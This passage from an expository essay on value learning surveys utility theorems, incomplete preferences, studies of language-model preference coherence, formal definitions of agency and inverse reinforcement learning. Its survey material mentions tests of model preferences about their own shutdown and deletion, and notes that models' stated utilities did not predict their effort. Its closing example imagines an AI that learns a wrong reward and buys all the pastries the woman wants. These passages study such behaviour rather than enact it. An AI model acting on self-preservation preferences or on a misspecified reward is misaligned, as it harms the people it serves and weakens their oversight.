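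One reply is to restrict u. If u may depend only on what is in the woman's bag when she gets home, then no u fits the cycle of pastry, fruit and roll, and finding a u that fits a thousand of her evenings is informative. Another reply is to count a utility function as an explanation only if it is much shorter than the policy, as some proposed measures of goal-directedness do. Either way, values may still have a compact form, but this is now a hypothesis about particular agents. Whoever decides what u may depend on supplies part of the answer, and the theorem doesn't specify how to decide.

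### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is hard to defend with a money pump. Suppose the woman has no preference between a pastry and fruit. If she is indifferent, adding 10p to the pastry will make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the 10p added, her preferences are incomplete, perhaps because one option is tastier and the other healthier, and she has no rate of exchange between taste and health.

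An agent with incomplete preferences can protect herself from a trader who would exploit them by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley described this policy in 2023. For example, an agent who has no preference between fruit and a pastry, with or without 10p, might trade a pastry and 10p for fruit. If she then traded the fruit for a plain pastry, she would have lost 10p. The policy makes her refuse the second trade, because she has already turned down a pastry with 10p. It protects her money without requiring her to form a preference between pastries and fruit. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a plan that is worse for it than another available plan. Sami Petersen then stated a rule of this kind formally and proved that it keeps an agent with incomplete preferences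 from following such plans. He also argued that an agent following the rule need not choose as if its preferences were complete.

Incomplete preferences can still be represented fairly compactly, by a small set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Wentworth described such an agent in 2019 as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto. The woman's committee might have one member for taste and one for health.

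Wentworth and Lorell later argued that the committee has a reason to give up its vetoes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on half of evenings she has fruit and can swap it for a pastry, which is worth +3 to taste and −1 to health. On the other half she has chips and can swap them for soup, which is worth −1 to taste and +3 to health. With vetoes, neither swap happens. If the members agree in advance to accept both, each gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on an average evening. Under the agreement she chooses as though she were maximising the sum of the two functions, so her preferences become complete.

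The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the woman can foresee both kinds of evening and bind herself. A system that plans far ahead probably meets these conditions more often than a person on her way home, so there may be some pressure towards a single utility function, though nothing compels it. The objection from incompleteness therefore weakens the claim that agents must have one utility function. It has little effect on the claim that values are compact, because a description of two functions and a veto rule is not much longer than a description of one function.

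Incompleteness does make learning harder. Where the committee disagrees, the woman's values don't determine what she does, and under Thornley's policy her choice depends on what she turned down earlier. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would see her choose differently on different evenings, though her tastes hadn't changed, and would treat the differences as noise.

### Bookkeeping or motive

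Even if the woman is perfectly coherent and an economist has measured her utilities, the numbers may not describe anything in her head. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, sets out the two usual positions in a long-running debate among social scientists. Realists take the claim that people choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs, as an empirical description of what causes action. Instrumentalists take it as a useful assumption that predicts well, whatever goes on inside people. On both views the utility function is an "as if" device, because it only represents an ordering mathematically. Blume and Easley agree, and consider the idea that the mind runs a utility-maximising algorithm a straw man.

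Tiefensee rejects both positions. She argues that rationality is a standard built into the practice of attributing beliefs and desires. When we see a man drink a glass of water and say that he wanted water, we have already picked the desire that makes sense of his drinking. People can be irrational in some respects, but a system that was irrational in every respect would not be an agent. If this is right, nothing forces agents to be coherent; observers just don't apply the word "agent" to things that are too incoherent. Coherence would then be part of the definition of an agent, but this may not suit Kosoy, because Tiefensee also thinks that how much irrationality an agent may show is a normative question. The definition would therefore contain a judgement that no amount of data could supply.

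Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends economists' practice of treating preferences as descriptions of choice. The objects of preference in decision theory are very specific, such as drinking coffee in the morning on a day when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Everyday explanations of behaviour are coarser, such as that a woman drank coffee because she wanted it. It is implausible that she has a separate mental state for each specific comparison, especially when she acts from habit. Thoma therefore leaves mental causes out of preferences and infers the coarse desires from the pattern of choices. One advantage is that the same mathematics applies to impulsive people, deliberate people, rats and pigeons.

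On the bookkeeping view, the compact form still summarizes an agent's choices, and whether agents must fit that form remains an open question. But the view weakens the inference from u to values. On Thoma's account, a learner that has recovered u has a very good summary of the agent's choices but still has to work out what the agent desires, such as coffee. Those desires may well be simpler than the summary, but the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't show what form desires take.

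### Whether AI systems become more coherent

Language models allow a more direct test of whether capability brings coherence, because researchers can put the same questions to systems of many sizes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, usually ten times. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around its own mean μ with its own variance σ², so that

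P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin-flip answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also gave gambles a value closer to the average value of their outcomes. In free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings changed little when Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, the wording or the labels of the options.

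Such a fit uses a separate free number for every outcome, so it shows that a utility function can describe the choices, but not that the values have a short description. They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a single weighted sum of a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the free numbers. This result is more relevant to compactness, because a single rule that covers many outcomes is closer to a compact value than a list is.

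When the models had no clear preference between two options, some always answered "A" and others always "B", whatever order the options were in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. That is reasonable, but it favors the models because the method never counts the pattern as incoherence.

Later researchers have applied stricter tests. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same set and made seven versions of each, with steadily more of whatever made it attractive or unattractive. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They compared 100 such ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, which gave 3,000 curves per model, and counted the curves that never fell as the outcome improved. For three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off and on, the results were:

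| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence did not simply rise with scale. The test is strict, since a single small dip makes a whole curve fail. If the seven win rates came in random order without ties, only one curve in 5,040 would pass, so even a 25% pass rate is far above what we would expect from a model with no preferences. Three models from one family are also weak evidence of a trend, particularly because developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

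Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined the structure of the inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models pairwise questions about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. If a single ordering with the same kind of noise on every item explained the answers, the choices would follow a rule. When a model chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it would choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

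This doesn't directly refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they let the noise differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, A beats B practically every time but beats C only 58% of the time, even though the means rank A over B over C. However, independent noise of any size can't produce outright cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found some. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

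A mixture of several consistent orderings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering did. This resembles Wentworth's committee, except that the members take turns and have no vetoes. But the number of orderings ranged from about one for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and some models needed several for plain facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. That is a factual inconsistency rather than a conflict of values, so extra orderings on moral questions may also be partly confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the orderings are.

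Consistency also seems to depend on what the choices are about. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs about topics such as their own shutdown, deletion and computing power. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed what he counts as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

None of these tests shows whether a model tries to bring about what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the ranking procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which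 is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Simply telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28, so they could have done better.

This result shows that a utility function can fit a system's stated choices very well and still fail to predict its effort. It doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, since a conscientious translator also does equally good work for every client. But if values are what an agent is trying to bring about, a good fit to stated choices isn't enough to show that the function describes the system's values.

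*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests how models make judgments on a person's behalf, a task closer to value learning. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what that user would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers $300 for one flight and $380 for another. The user should then prefer the second flight until it costs $80 more than the first. When asked for that difference directly, the models gave answers that persistently disagreed with their separate valuations, and no single set of dollar values fitted both. Errors in the learner would therefore make a perfectly coherent user look incoherent.

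### Consistent answers and consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Mazeika and colleagues'. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. For tasks with a known right answer, they split a model's error into squared bias, which comes from its average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing between attempts. They measured incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. In an invented example, a small model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, scores 25%. A larger model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, scores 60%, even though its total error is much lower.

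The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questionnaires, mostly with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between attempts at the same question, where long and short attempts were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models grew, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

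The finding about long reasoning doesn't necessarily contradict Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves coherence, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for unusually long, but usually fell slightly when they gave models a larger reasoning budget.

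Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, measure whether a model's answers to questions with no right answer are consistent with one another. They average the answers over repeated attempts before looking for cycles, which removes much of the variance that Hägele and colleagues study. A model could rank kayaks, cash and poverty relief without a cycle and still make a different programming mistake on every attempt. Another model could have cyclic preferences among those options but make the same programming mistake every time, and so score zero for incoherence on Hägele and colleagues' measure. Coherence can therefore rise with scale on one measure and fall on the other without contradiction.

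Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is limited to tasks in which the training objective was nearly the same as the intended one. They expect more capable models to make consistent errors when designers specify the objective badly, because those models will be better at pursuing the objective as specified.

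## How to tell agents from other things

A learner that has to find another agent in its model of the world needs a test that the woman passes and the lamp posts fail. Having a utility function is too weak a test, since Shah's twitching robot has one. Kosoy's argument also requires the test to be short. Researchers have written down several exact tests since 2018, and four cases show where the tests agree and disagree.

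A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20°C and off when it rises above that. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it has risen over the last few seconds, so on average it drifts towards sugar. A cat has learned that the noise of a particular cupboard means food. A company sets its prices to maximise profit.

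### The intentional stance

Most of the tests go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. For Dennett, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance, and there is no further question about whether it "really" has beliefs.

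*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near 20°C". A neural network that plays go may choose every move without looking ahead, yet the intentional stance can still suit it, because "it is trying to win" is far shorter than the long list of numbers that describes it mechanically.

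This makes agency depend on what an observer finds useful, which seems to count against its being a natural category. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who can predict every particle on Earth and so never need the intentional stance. A woman hears her husband say on the phone that he'll be home by seven with a bottle of wine, and she predicts his arrival from that one sentence. The Martians need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and her success would look like magic to them. Dennett concluded that they would be missing a real pattern. His argument resembles Wentworth's about trees, since any observer who can't track every particle has a reason to use the summary.

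### Goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues turned "predicts well" into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. Let D be the probability that the device explanations give to the observed actions, averaged over all the rules under consideration, and let A be the corresponding average over all the goals. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

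P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

The agents needn't always act optimally. Each one takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over different values of ε.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device rule chose the next move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead, which allows nearly 300 trillion rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were nearly 300 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. Those odds rose to about 98,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Although it wandered, that balloon was so hard to reach that simple device rules explained the route even less well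 than pursuing a goal did.

In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation won overwhelmingly if the list of possible agents included some that change their goals, and the device explanation won overwhelmingly if it didn't. Whether the observer classes something as an agent therefore depends on which agents the observer thought of in advance. The same would be true of a cat that leaves its dinner to chase a fly.

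The method also has trouble when the observer considers every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. Devices then include planning programs with a goal written into them. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planner, say c bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise much above 2^c. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, because planning takes time. But they don't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, though it isn't obvious how heavy it should be.

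Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two more objections. First, a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that no goal could shorten it. Second, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so a method that looks only at what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent.

### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

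Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if it learned that those actions had different effects. The company is an agent by this definition because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not, since it would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this.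 If the mouse starts choosing left, its rule for choosing depends on where the cheese tends to be.

The full procedure does this for every variable in a causal model. The experimenter changes how each variable depends on its causes and records which other dependencies change in response. Two further experiments separate decisions from values. In the first, the experimenter stops the mouse's move from affecting anything. If the mouse's rule for moving then stops responding to where the cheese is, the rule was responding for the sake of the move's effects, so the move is a decision. In the second, the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it wanted the position only as a means. Cheese passes the corresponding test, so the procedure labels it as something the mouse values for its own sake.

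This procedure tests for agency and also identifies what the agent values, which is roughly what Kosoy wants from f. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies the decisions, the values and which agent each belongs to. Two of the assumptions are that every agent responds to every change by maximising its expected utility, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Neither holds for people, because they don't respond perfectly and an experimenter can't manipulate them so freely.

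The thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat *together with its designers* passes. For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. The bacterium probably fails too, since *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest and a single cell doesn't learn to stop. Natural selection would eventually change the lineage if sugar became useless, so the system that adapts is the bacterium together with its evolution.

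This result makes it harder to know whose values to learn. If a frozen policy gets its agency from the process that made it, the values the test finds may belong to that process rather than to the policy. For example, evolution favors having offspring, but a person who uses contraception may not want any.

The procedure also fails in the situation that value learning aims for. When a robot and a human share the same utility, which the robot has to learn from the human's choices, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. By this test, an AI that had learned to serve the woman perfectly would be part of her. The flaw is less harmful for a company, where it seems about right to count the staff as one agent to the extent that they all pursue its profit.

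*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it *functional agency*. The name makes clear that the definition concerns what a system does, not what it experiences, so Bensinger's example of a mind that only feels would not qualify.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

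The assumption has to allow for bad agents as well as good ones. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves that level, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, the policy picks an action d with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of d. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more reliably. If π is the system's real policy, π_β is this model of it, and each decision has k options, then

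MEG = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(d) − log(1/k)) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time is easiest to predict when the model also says 80%. The average log probability of its moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The woman, who went left on seventeen evenings out of twenty, scores about 0.27 for reaching the bakery, whether she loves pastries or only succumbs to the smell.

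Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, as it should. A goal that the system can't affect always scores zero. But β may be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse did so well or so badly by accident. (Kosoy's own competence score, g, rests on a similar idea.) They add that the score could be made negative when the system does worse than chance.

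When the goal is unknown, the method searches a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff, a gusty wind and a goal in one corner. As policies became more random, their scores fell towards zero. The researchers then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored optimal policies. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the optimal policy always heads for the *nearest* goal squares, just as it would if those were the only goal. The utility function that predicted best was therefore narrower than the real one, and a value learner could make the same mistake. For example, someone who always buys coffee at the café by her office may be happy with any café.

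The score also depends on which variables the observer measures. If goals can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the state of the world. If the observer doesn't measure what the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

The score also grows with the number of decisions a system makes. A thermostat that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and if each is the only optimal one, its daily total is about 1,000. The mouse with one perfect decision scores 0.69. This doesn't make the thermostat more of an agent than the mouse, so comparisons between different kinds of system need some correction, such as a score per decision.

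Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) develop these problems with two examples in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there's no cheese in the maze, a mouse that is desperately looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that is wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse wherever it goes, a mouse that wants to be swallowed looks the same as one that doesn't. These examples seem less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

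The example of two mice is harder to answer. If each mouse watches the other, one may walk away from the cheese because it can't smell well or because it's bluffing, and the observer can't tell which without a model of what that mouse thinks the other will do. Companies that watch each other's prices are in the same position as the mice all the time. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

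Applied to the four cases, the definitions give roughly these verdicts:

| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only with its designers | High score per decision |
| Bacterium | Probably a device | Only with its evolution | Low score per decision |
| Cat | Agent | Agent | High, if the observer guesses what it's after |
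| Company | Probably an agent | Agent | Depends on whether the target is profit, sales or something else |

Only the first two verdicts on the thermostat and Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the company come from the papers. The rest come from applying the definitions as stated. The definitions give the same verdict on the cat and mostly on the company, but differ on the simple systems. This shouldn't be much of a problem for Kosoy, because she needs a rule that finds people, and her scheme has a later step for discarding whatever else the rule finds. Each definition also fits on a page, which helps her. But each starts from a list of variables, goals or rules that somebody has already chosen, and a learner looking at raw data has no such list.

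### What success implies about an agent's insides

A different approach is to assume only that a system succeeds and derive what else must be true of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between two such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability possible.

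Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state. Then anyone who can query the policy can work out an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the icy floor, P is 0.75. If an agent can handle goals of 101 steps and falls short of the best possible by at most 10%, the estimate of P is within 0.065 of the true value. With goals of 1,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.02.

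The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the agent can succeed either by slipping at most k times in its next hundred moves or by slipping more than k times, and must choose one at the start. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice flips when k reaches about 25, the agent slips about a quarter of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or whether its preferences are coherent.

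The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, its rules don't change, the agent can see all of it, and the agent never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last two restrictions, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), similarly mixes two altered versions of an environment and finds the proportion at which an optimal policy changes its decision. The theorem does require agents to look ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities.

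These results partly support the picture behind Kosoy's claim, since they show that a competent agent must have some structure, whatever its design. But that structure is a model of the world, not a set of values. Richens and colleagues distinguish their method from two related ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to get the third, and an observer of the woman at the fork has only some of her policy.

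Their agents also differ from the woman because someone else gives them their goals. A taxi driver who can get to any address must know the city, so a passenger could learn the street plan by naming enough destinations, but wouldn't learn where the driver goes on her day off.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on the observer's choices. They start from a standard account in which an agent has four properties, and claim that each is relative to a *frame*, a set of commitments the observer must make first. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

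- *Individuality.* An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. But a man feeling his way with a stick could end at his hand or at the tip of the stick. For a neural network that learns by trial and error, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy change with the choice.
- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't act. To tell these apart, Abel and colleagues turn to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
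- *Goals.* One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Calling these goals meaningless requires some extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- *Adaptivity.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. If only a change in the rule counts, it isn't.

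Abel and colleagues are surely right that an observer needs some commitments, but it doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary, as they claim. An observer who drew a boundary around the back half of a cat and the sofa cushion next to it would predict very little. They mention that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett's view suggests. If many learners did that and ended up with similar frames, agency would be a natural concept in the sense that matters here.

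Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A cup on a train table is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform. Physicists still treat velocity as objective, because a simple rule converts one figure into the other, and at everyday speeds all observers agree on how fast any two things are moving relative to each other. The useful question about agency is therefore whether similar rules connect its frames.

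Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out something an agent values but includes its immediate causes, their procedure will label those causes as the agent's values. An observer who measures a company's sales but not its profit will conclude that the company values sales, and anyone who knows what is missing can correct the error. MacDermott and colleagues prove a similar result for their measure of goal-directedness. If a decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's.

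Goals are the difficult case. The nearest thing to a conversion rule is the constant that limits how much description lengths can differ between programming languages, and it can be large. Rajcic and Søgaard add that every goal has a more specific version that fits the same behaviour. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese (perhaps including cream cheese), or to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Experiments like Kenton and colleagues' could settle many of these questions one at a time, by swapping the cheese for something else, but never all of them.

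Agency can therefore depend on a frame and still be a natural concept, but this dependence makes the short definition less useful than it looks. A physicist can use either the train's frame or the platform's, as long as she uses it consistently. But the choice of boundary matters to a designer who tells an AI to serve an agent's values, because the woman, her family and her employer are all agents under some choice of boundary, and they want different things.

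### Momentum or fitness

The LessWrong essay that denies that agency is a natural kind compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit saw it. In Parfit's view, questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about memory, character and so on, and "same person" is a useful summary that fails in odd cases. Likewise, the essay argues, questions about agency are really about how a system keeps its boundary, models itself and processes information. According to the essay, people who forget this tend to assume that real agents must be heading towards some ideal, such as perfect utility maximisation, and to treat humans as failed attempts at it.

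The essay also grants that agency is among the most useful concepts for prediction, and classes it with temperature, species and weeds. This is a large concession for Kosoy's purposes, because temperature is the textbook example of a natural latent. One commenter replied that any animal that moves around, senses things and manipulates them has a reason to form the concept of an agent. The commenter also thought that a utility function describing a human's behaviour would be at least as complicated as the human genome, but that claim is about one person's V, not about f.

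Species and weeds are less encouraging comparisons than temperature. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew a similar distinction in 2018 when he asked whether intelligence and rationality are more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, applies to everything with mass, and obeys simple laws. Fitness is also real and central to biology, but an organism's fitness depends on countless details of its body and surroundings, and nobody expects a simple formula for it. Ngo called the view that rationality is like momentum *realism about rationality*, and he was sceptical of it.

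A forum debate titled *We are confused about agency* addresses the same question. The original post compares agency to biological life, which has general principles such as natural selection and hard limits from thermodynamics, but also a huge variety of mechanisms. Its author thinks that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but doesn't expect an elegant theory of *bounded* agents, meaning those with limited time and memory. One critic compared the field today to physics before Einstein, when anomalies in the old ideas of space and time were clues to a better theory. Another argued that a proper theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are relaxed. The author replied that this is a condition such a theory would have to meet, not a reason to think one exists. That seems right, though the failure to find a theory so far isn't strong evidence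 against one.

Fitness would suit Kosoy in one respect, because she needs only the general relation to be short, and the principle of natural selection is short even though the fitness of any particular beetle isn't. But f has to work on people, who are bounded, and the existing definitions are short partly because they include so little about limits. Orseau and colleagues represent all of an agent's failings by the error rate ε, MacDermott and colleagues represent them by β, and Kenton and colleagues assume there are none. The first two definitions treat the woman's right turns on three evenings out of twenty as noise. If she turned right because she was tired or had promised herself to eat less sugar, they lose the evidence that a value learner most needs.

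## Inferring values from behaviour with a model of how people plan

An observer can interpret the woman's right turns only after learning how she gets from her tastes to a choice of street. A right turn shows that she values fruit if she buys what she'll be glad of the next day, but if she follows whatever smells good, it may show only which way the wind was carrying the smells. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observer has already been given this knowledge as a planner, which the observer can run backwards to infer reward from behaviour.

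### One route, many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the states, the actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the agent's optimal behaviour, and must find the reward function. Ng and Russell wanted the reward and not just a copy of the behaviour, partly because the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description", as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Kosoy's argument relies on a similar hope.

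A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every route equally good. Rescaling the rewards also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, as before. Ng and Russell chose a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives. This rules out the all-zero function, but it is a convention for choosing among the candidates and adds no evidence about the woman.

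Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada had described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999, called *potential shaping*. Let R₁(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Let γ be the discount rate, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's, and let Φ assign any number at all to each state. Then

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as R₁. For the walk home, take γ = 1, and let Φ be 10 on the bakery's street and 0 everywhere else.

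| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From the fork to the bakery's street | 0 | 10 |
| From the bakery's street to home, with a pastry | 3 | −7 |
| From the fork to the greengrocer's street | 0 | 0 |
| From the greengrocer's street to home, with fruit | 2 | 2 |

The left route is worth 3 in total and the right route 2, whichever column we use. But the second column describes a woman who loves turning left and hates pastries. On longer walks the added terms cancel in the same way, except for a constant that depends on where she starts.

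Another ambiguity comes from chance. Suppose the bakery has pastries on nine evenings out of ten. A reward of 3 for a pastry and 0 for bare shelves averages 2.7, and so does a reward of 2 for a pastry and 9 for bare shelves. She chooses which street to take but doesn't control whether the shelves are bare, so her choices depend only on the average. An AI that learned the second function and wanted to please her would buy all the pastries before she arrived, because that function gives bare shelves the higher reward.

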